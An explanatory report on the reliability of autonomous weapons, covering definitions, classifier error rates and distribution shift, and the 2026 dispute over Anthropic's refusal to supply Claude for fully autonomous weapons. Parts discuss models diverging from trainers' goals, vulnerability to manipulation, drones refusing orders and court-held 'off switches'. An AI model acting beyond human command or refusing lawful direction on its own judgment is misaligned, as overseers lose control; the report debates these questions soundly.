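# How reliable autonomous weapons are, and the safety standards they would need before deployment

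## What autonomous weapons are, and what reliability and safety mean for them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades, and not all of them use artificial intelligence. A military drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot on the ground makes all the decisions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two years, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

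Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The White House ordered another update in 2026. The definitions below follow the 2023 text, and most other definitions are either similar to those or deliberately different.

### Three degrees of autonomy

The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what they leave to the operator.

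A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This class includes certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks its seeker onto one tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the target. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the final approach, but a person must choose the target.

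An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses what to attack by itself, while a person watches and can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles because a sailor would have only seconds to approve each burst, though the crew can still switch it off.

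Other autonomous weapons need nobody watching. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Whoever launches such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when.

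People in the field often call these three arrangements "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The classification depends on who picked the target and how precisely they specified it, and hardly at all on how clever the machine is. The US Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. So a drone that an operator sends after one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same drone is an autonomous weapon if its orders are to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a ten-kilometre square. This report uses the second case as its example from here on.

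### Disputes over the definition

The core idea has wide support. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find roughly the same "standard view" at the Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. They argue that this view is too broad because it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, though the Defense Department exempts mines from the Directive. Stricter definitions have the opposite problem. Britain's defence ministry used to require that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no such weapons and planned none.

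Because a definition also determines what a treaty would cover, diplomats have spent years arguing over single words. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, followed the argument over "identify". The word poses little problem if identifying a target means recognising an object that fits a profile. But if it means creating the profile, the definition would exclude many existing weapons, because people write their profiles. A later draft, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), kept the word but made clear that the definition still covers a weapon when a human operator has set the target's parameters. "Lethal" was equally contentious. The United States, Russia and China were among the states that wanted to keep it, while others objected that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality.

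Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026 (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). It refers to systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think even this wording is too broad. Debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so the wording would include purely defensive interceptors.

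Better wording would not settle every case, because a weapon may be able to do more than its owners let it do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. The facts can also be in doubt, as in Libya, where a 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

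The line can also blur when time passes between choosing a target and reaching it. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. According to Just Security, the Directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for tanks one at a time. If they do, software is choosing the targets, which a person did at the start.

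### One engagement, step by step

The drone with orders to attack armoured vehicles first searches its square, flying a pattern with a camera running. Software does this easily. The next step is detection, when something stands out from the background, such as a warm rectangle at the edge of a wood. At this point the system has registered only that an object is there.

The drone's software then classifies the rectangle, which might be a tank, a tractor, a bus or a wreck from last week, by comparing it with what it has learned about each. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may do this too, and show the result on an operator's screen with a box around the object.

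The next step is selection, the decision to attack this particular vehicle. The Directive classifies weapons by who makes that decision. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person has chosen the vehicle or the specific group it belongs to. With an operator-supervised weapon, the software chooses, and a person has until impact, or some earlier point of no return, to stop the attack. With the drone in the example, nobody looks at the rectangle. People decided beforehand on the area, the hours, the type of target and whether to launch, but they did so without seeing this vehicle. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy accepts this in principle. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control of each shot.

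Guided missiles have long handled the timing and final approach of an attack without help. The last step is damage assessment, which means checking whether the drone destroyed the vehicle, whether it was in fact a tank, and who else was nearby. Software can compare pictures from before and after, but a drone that blows itself up also destroys its camera, so somebody has to send a second drone or a patrol to look. If nobody does, a mistaken attack may go into the records as a success, and any error rate calculated from those records will be too low.

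### Image classifiers and frontier models

"AI" in autonomous weapons covers two different kinds of software. Drones today mostly carry narrow systems. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each entry on a fixed list, such as tank, lorry, car or none of these. A tracker follows one object from frame to frame so the drone can keep steering towards it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. Onboard computer vision could identify and rank targets, and the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, Russia's V2U drone goes further, with software that finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator.

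A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. It accepts text, images and other data, and produces open-ended output, such as a plan, a list of targets with reasons, or a series of commands to other programs. Steering a drone into a tank does not require a frontier model. One would more plausibly be used for higher-level tasks, such as combining reports from many sensors, dividing twenty targets among twenty drones, or deciding whether an attack should go ahead. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps.

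The Pentagon is moving some way in this direction. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The department's AI chief also announced a network of AI agents to support commanders, but an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how it would treat a headquarters planning model that, in effect, chooses what the weapons hit.

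Evidence about how reliable image classifiers are is little help in judging frontier models, and vice versa. A classifier can answer only from a fixed list of categories, and engineers can count its mistakes on a set of labelled pictures, whereas a frontier model can go wrong in ways nobody anticipated. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was talking about frontier models when he argued in 2026 that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the record of image trackers in Ukraine is not evidence for or against his claim.

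### Reliability, safety, predictability and security

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions and for a stated time. If the drone finds and hits an armoured vehicle on 95 of 100 half-hour trial flights over open farmland in daylight, its estimated reliability is 95% for flights of that length in those conditions. The trials don't measure its reliability in other conditions, such as over a town at dusk.

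Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a 95% success rate is not enough to establish that either. The drone may be safe enough if it flew into an empty field on the other five flights, but hardly anyone would call it safe if it hit a school bus on one of them, even though its reliability would be the same. The 95 successes need checking as well, because a drone can destroy the right tank and also kill a family standing beside it. A drone that never attacked would be very safe but useless. The US Department of Defense explicitly rules out that solution by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Directive does not define "acceptable" numerically.

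Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the weapon will do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes it as a requirement alongside reliability, and a weapon can have one without the other. Our drone might hit an armoured vehicle nearly every time while its commander has no idea whether that vehicle will be on an open road or next to a hospital. A drone that always mistakes combine harvesters for tanks is unreliable but predictable, and a commander who knows about the fault can keep the drone away from farms at harvest time.

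Security deals with failures that someone causes on purpose. An enemy may put out decoys, jam the drone's navigation, feed it a false position or break into its software. The enemy looks for whatever works and repeats it, so testers cannot measure a failure rate once and rely on it. A drone that performed well in every trial may fail on every flight the following month.

Even a weapon that identifies objects perfectly could strike an unlawful target, because an object's legal status can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to move troops, then loses that status when the army hands it back. A weapon that struck the bus afterwards would have correctly identified the vehicle but attacked civilians. Tanks and military radars seldom change status like this, so the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that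 are military by nature.

### Missed targets and unintended engagements

The drone can fail by not attacking a real armoured vehicle, which is a missed target, or by attacking something its operators did not mean to hit, which is an unintended engagement. The US Department of Defense counts unacceptable collateral damage, such as harm to a family beside the vehicle, as an unintended engagement too.

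Where the two errors come from recognition, they trade off against each other. A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the drone attacks. Tanks tend to score higher than other vehicles, but the scores overlap, so a tank under a camouflage net may score lower than a lorry with a pipe on its roof. With a higher threshold, the drone attacks fewer lorries but misses more tanks, and a lower threshold has the opposite effect.

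A hypothetical example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Tanks score 3 on average and other vehicles score 0, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The square contains 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, and the drone's software checks each of them once.

| Threshold | Tanks missed | Other vehicles taken for tanks | Tanks flagged, of 10 | Others flagged, of 1,000 |
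|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 8.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.003% | 1.6 | 0.03 |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier correctly rejects nearly 98% of the other vehicles, but most of what it flags is still not a tank because there are so many other vehicles. At the highest threshold, it makes almost no false identifications but misses most of the tanks.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A low threshold makes sense on a warship, where a missed missile can kill the crew and there may be little else in the air that the gun could hit by mistake. Over a road full of refugees, a high threshold makes more sense because a mistaken attack could kill civilians. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to make the system better at distinguishing targets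 from everything else, with a better sensor, better training data or a second look from closer range.

### Four terms from engineering

To show that such a weapon is fit for use, engineers verify and validate it. Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, such as a contract's requirement that a classifier recognise 95% of the tanks in a set of test pictures. Validation means checking that the requirements and the system suit the real task. A classifier can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, all the test pictures were taken in summer and the army means to fight in snow.

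A system's operating envelope is the range of places, weather, targets and opposition for which it has been designed and tested. For the drone in the example, the envelope has so far been farmland in daylight, with nobody trying to fool the drone.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For this drone, it would have to identify the harm to avoid, such as an attack on a bus, list each way that harm could happen, and give evidence that each is rare enough. A record of hitting a tank on 95 flights out of 100 would be part of that evidence, but not the most useful part, because it leaves out what happened on the other five flights.

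## Amodei's argument that the technology is not yet reliable enough

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to drop every restriction on how the military could use it. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the talks were close to collapse, Amodei defended both refusals, first in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, and the next day in an interview that CBS News published as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He objected to surveillance because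 of privacy and gaps in the law, but his case against supplying autonomous weapons depends much more on what the technology can do.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the statement and the interview contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, are vital to the defence of democracies.
2. Fully autonomous weapons may become necessary too, because adversaries may have them.
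3. Today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.
4. The guardrails that such weapons need do not exist.
5. A company should not knowingly supply a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk.
6. So Anthropic should not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons yet.

Amodei uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the choice of target and the attack. That clearly covers a drone that hunts for armoured vehicles by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers operator-supervised weapons such as the Phalanx. "Partially autonomous" is not a category in Directive 3000.09, so the two sides could have agreed on the principle and still disagreed about particular weapons.

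Amodei's argument leaves open the use of fully autonomous weapons once they are reliable enough. He told CBS News that Anthropic is not categorically against them and that he worries the United States may need to keep up. Campaigners who want a treaty to ban such weapons would accept neither point. The second point also makes his own position harder to defend, because waiting for weapons a country may need is risky. He didn't explain how he would weigh that risk against the harm an unreliable weapon could do.

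Nearly every military product puts somebody at risk, so the fifth step needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Amodei didn't give an error rate for Claude in either place or say how low it would have to be. He also didn't say whether Claude should be compared with soldiers, who make mistakes too. Without those details, "not reliable enough" is the professional judgement of a developer who knows the product well, and outsiders can't easily check it.

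Amodei's argument has some support from outside Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is higher when a model acts with little or no supervision. The Defense Department's case against Anthropic also lends support to his argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. Michael attributed the risk to Anthropic, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If that is right, frontier models in general have this problem, which is close to what Amodei had said.

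Amodei's claim is about the technology "today", which meant February 2026. Anthropic has released more capable models since then, so someone has to check the claim again for each new generation.

### Wrong targets, and orders that nobody can refuse

One of Amodei's two worries is technical. He told CBS News that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" which nobody has solved. This could cause a weapon to pick the wrong person, shoot a civilian, fire on its own side or fail to show the judgement a soldier would.

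Amodei's other worry is oversight. He asked the interviewer to imagine an army of ten million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. The rules that hold soldiers to account depend on each soldier using common sense. A general who wants to do something monstrous needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Drones don't provide that check, so Amodei wants a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no".

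Suppose engineers made all ten million drones attack exactly what their orders specified and nothing else. No drone would mistake a bus for a tank. But if the people in charge ordered an attack on a crowd of protesters, the drones would carry that out just as accurately, whereas unreliable drones might have failed. Better engineering can therefore remove the worry about wrong targets while leaving the worry about oversight unchanged or even making it worse.

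Better oversight wouldn't prevent targeting errors either. A judge with the power to switch off the fleet could stop a government that was misusing it over weeks, but couldn't intervene in the few seconds between a drone misidentifying a bus as a target and hitting it.

The two worries overlap in the need for judgement. In the statement, Amodei wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" of professional troops. A soldier needs judgement both to notice that the vehicle ahead is full of children and to recognise that an order is illegal. Engineers might try to build a drone that refuses illegal orders, but this would create a new reliability problem, because the drone would have to tell legal orders from illegal ones and detect orders forged by an enemy. Someone would still have to decide whose orders the drone should obey.

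According to Amodei, Anthropic proposed joint research with the Defense Department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and suggested building prototypes in a sandbox, a closed setting where mistakes hurt nobody. The Department did not accept. Amodei told CBS that officials weren't interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning", though this is only his account. Joint trials could have produced some of the figures his argument lacks, such as how often Claude picks the wrong target and under what conditions, but they would not have settled who should control the weapons.

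### Whether the claim covers simpler systems

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over a possible future use of Claude. As of April 2026, the Defense Department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the field had run into either of its two restrictions.

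Amodei's reliability claim concerns frontier models, so it does not show whether other kinds of AI are reliable enough for weapons. An army could accept everything he says about Claude and still field a drone that carries only an image classifier, if it had separate evidence that the classifier was good enough.

The oversight worry applies much more widely. Ten million drones controlled by a few people pose the same problem whether they run frontier models or classifiers. Classifiers may even be worse in this respect, because they cannot recognise an illegal order, let alone refuse one.

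Amodei said of fully autonomous weapons in general that the guardrails "don't exist today." That claim is too broad, because militaries have operated some autonomous weapons for decades and the Defense Department has had an approval process for them since 2012. The claim is easier to defend for weapons that a frontier model controls, or for fleets of millions.

Some systems would combine both kinds of software, using a frontier model to assign targets and a simple tracker to steer each drone to its target. Even if the tracker is very dependable, the doubts about frontier models still apply fully to the choice of targets. A rule that covered only the software on board the drone would leave out the model that assigns the targets.

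### What Amodei wrote before and after

A month before the statement, Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he imagined a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" controlled by powerful AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also accepted that such weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. His main concern was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He was worried about a handful of people controlling very effective weapons. In February he put much more weight on the possibility that the weapons would be unreliable.

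According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei explained in emails he exchanged with Michael between December 2025 and March 2026 that Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare, given its training and testing. In an email of 15 January, before the essay came out, he said the company's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave". The emails are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic argued from reliability because this was more comfortable in a contract dispute than expressing distrust of its own government. The essay and the emails probably differ in emphasis because the essay was largely about powerful AI that might arrive in the future, while the emails were about a product that the Department wanted to use straight away.

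Amodei returned to the subject in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he wrote after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. He discusses autonomous weapons under the heading of civil liberties, and his argument is entirely about oversight. He wants the weapons, and especially any AI that coordinates them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", and that developers could also train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it. He would ban fully autonomous weapons domestically, including for police work, but sees a case for using them against foreign adversaries and gives the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example.

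Amodei neither repeated nor withdrew his claim that frontier models are too unreliable for weapons. In the same essay, he proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, patterned on aviation safety, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He did not include reliability in weapons, which is a little surprising given how much he had emphasized it in February.

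Throughout 2026, Amodei has accepted that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons and insisted that conditions be met first. He has become more specific about oversight, but he has not said how reliable the weapons would have to be to satisfy him.

### Who should decide

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, had set out its position before the dispute became public. On 9 January 2026 he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause, under which the supplier adds no limits of its own, into every contract to buy AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Three days later he accused the company of trying to seize such a veto over military operations. These events are all in the record reviewed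 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The word "veto" reflects a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the two court cases that followed. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company".

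Jo Ling Kent, who interviewed Amodei for CBS News, objected that Boeing builds aircraft for the military and doesn't tell it what to do with them. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, whereas AI is new and the computation that goes into models doubles every four months. Kent pointed out that at this pace the government would never catch up. Amodei answered that it only has to catch up once, because the issues are few. That isn't very convincing, since new models may well raise new issues. He could also have pointed out that an aircraft maker does tell the air force how fast and how high a plane can safely fly. But those limits are advice that a commander may override in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition in the contract.

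Amodei's stronger arguments were that Anthropic is a good judge of what its own models can do reliably, that a private company may choose what to sell, and that the Department could hire someone else. He also conceded much of the democratic argument, saying that it was untenable in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to settle such questions between them, and that doing so was Congress's job. He thinks Anthropic has to draw a line until Congress acts.

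The democratic argument is strong on who has the authority, but it doesn't address reliability. An elected government may be entitled to accept the risk of a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, but its decision doesn't make the weapon more accurate. The word "lawful" doesn't set much of a reliability standard either. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the Department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Directive 3000.09 is the Department's own policy, and the Department can rewrite it as long as it tells the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. In practice, "any lawful use" leaves many of these decisions to the Department rather than to elected legislators.

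Michael also raised a practical objection in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. A commander under attack would not want to call a supplier for permission. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. She also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems, and can't see what the Department asks it to do. Those findings undercut the charge that Anthropic had a veto, but they also show that the restriction was a weak safeguard, because it was a promise in a contract and Anthropic might never have found out if the Department had broken it.

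The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic forbids. Michael said on CNBC in November that its terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, far more than Amodei's two exceptions, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael may have had in mind Anthropic's general usage policy, which prohibits designing weapons, but Lin found that the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Department. In February, the Pentagon told CBS that it had accepted both exceptions in principle. Amodei replied that the text it sent was full of phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which would have let officials set the exceptions aside.

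OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His verdict should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken the business. Hegseth's instruction of 9 January applies to every AI supplier, which suggests that the limits on OpenAI's models come mainly from existing law and the Department's own policy, along with any technical safeguards the company adds. A supplier that accepts those terms avoids claiming a veto, but it relies on rules that set no figure for acceptable failures and that the Department can change after signing.

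### The court cases

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Department issued two formal designations in March, each under a different statute, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

Lin struck down one of the two designations on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that she left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means, and that the other designation was not part of the case before her.

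On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

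Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the appeals ruling could affect whether suppliers raise concerns about reliability. If a company trains a model to refuse a task because the model performs it badly, the majority's reading appears to let the government treat that refusal as a security risk, even if the engineering reason is sound. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could use the designation against any contractor whose restrictions it dislikes, even if they are lawful and applied in good faith.

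Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the February talks failed, but by November Michael told CNBC that it no longer used the model for war activities.

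## How errors arise when a weapon recognises targets

Researchers know more about how the small recognition programs on today's drones go wrong than about how frontier models in weapons do. The software on a drone that hunts armoured vehicles marks possible vehicles in the camera image, gives each one a label and a confidence score, and attacks if the score is above a threshold. Each later step uses only the output of earlier steps, so an early mistake is hard to correct.

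### From image to attack

With a wide-angle lens, a tank a kilometre away may be only a dozen pixels long, and dusk, smoke or rain can blur even those. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres, and at 2 km in the best conditions. A thermal camera picks up warm engines at night, but software trained only on daylight photographs may not recognise the vehicles. Training images for such conditions can be scarce. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that KIIT-MiTA, a collection of military scenes photographed from drones, leaves out night and thermal conditions.

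If the software fails to detect an object, the later steps never examine it. Research on self-driving cars suggests that this is a common failure in unfamiliar surroundings. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one collection of road images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. In a weapon, a miss can be dangerous even though an overlooked tank survives, because the software may find a tank but overlook the people standing next to it.

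The software labels an object by comparing it with what it has learned from examples. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, stresses that the software does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. Because its list of labels is fixed, it may label a mobile crane as a rocket launcher if the training pictures included no such crane. Even if the list includes "none of these", engineers need examples of everything that belongs under that label.

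A weapon can also mistake a wreck for a working target. A Ukrainian drone commander says in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that the HX-2, a German attack drone, can find targets by itself but cannot tell whether they have already been destroyed. Decoys exploit the same weakness, since a dummy tank only needs to share the features that the software has learned to look for. Civilian versions of military vehicles are even harder to distinguish. If an army and a building firm buy the same lorries, the image may contain nothing that separates the two, so a sharper camera won't help.

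The confidence score should express how likely the label is to be right. If a detector is well calibrated, for example, about 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 are labelled correctly. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often fails when a detector moves to a new setting. The scores may be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the type and size of object. Engineers can correct the scores with labelled images from the new setting, but an army may have few such images of a place it is about to attack.

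Poor calibration also makes the threshold unreliable. Suppose engineers set it at 0.95 because only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 scored higher than that in trials. In a region with different lorries, one in 50 might score above 0.95, and the drone would attack civilian vehicles 20 times as often at the same threshold. Better-calibrated scores would let it hold its fire more often when it is likely to be wrong, but they would not improve its vision. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

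### Why most alarms can be false

When valid targets are rare, most of the objects that a seemingly accurate detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose a search area contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets, and the detector finds 95% of the targets but wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 targets and 19.8 of the 990 other objects, so only 32% of the objects it flags are valid targets. It still classifies 98% of all the objects correctly, and manufacturers would probably advertise that figure.

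If engineers reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about one object instead of 20, and 91% of the objects it flags are valid targets. In general, if a share *p* of all objects are valid targets, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged objects that are valid targets is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In the table, *d* stays at 95% while *p* and *f* vary.

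| Valid targets among 1,000 objects | Choices that are right, at 2% false alarms | Choices that are right, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 32% | 91% |
| 1 | 5% | 49% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same detector can therefore work very well over a tank battle but very badly over a quiet district. If the tanks left an hour before the drone arrived, every alarm is false, and even at the lower false-alarm rate the drone will on average flag one object to attack. A drone that explodes on impact attacks only once. If it encounters the objects in random order, the table gives the chance that the first one it flags is a valid target.

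The calculation assumes that the software checks each object once. A real drone checks many frames a second, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. But it will often make the same mistake about the same tractor in frame after frame, so the overall chance of error isn't the error rate multiplied by the number of frames.

To use this formula, a buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate among the objects the drone will meet. Researchers used to report something close to it. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, the main measures were once the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Recent work mostly reports accuracy and average precision, a score that combines a detector's results over many thresholds. Both are useful for comparing detectors, but a commander can't use either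 to predict how many buses the drone will flag.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The best-known military example is a US Air Force experiment from 2021, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first worked with one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent".

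The 90% in the headline was the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not a measured accuracy. The experiment therefore shows a failure of calibration as well as of recognition. Simpson blamed the training data. He gave no sample size, and the program was experimental, so the 25% illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about target recognition in general.

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, has had similar trouble. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts; in bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, describes models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front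 of green jungle instead of yellow dust. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused difficulties. These figures are at least two years old, and current models may well do better.

In newer tests from the Dutch research organisation TNO, described in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They covered the pictures with grey bars, or with specks and streaks imitating snow and rain, in steps from none of the image to all of it. They then tested whether several versions of CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, could identify the vehicle.

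One of the better versions got 81% right on clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars covered about 80% of the image, and by 60 points when simulated rain covered the same share. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, whereas streaks of rain break up every part. Heat maps of another version showed that its focus had already begun to shift from the vehicle to the background when rain covered only a fifth of the picture.

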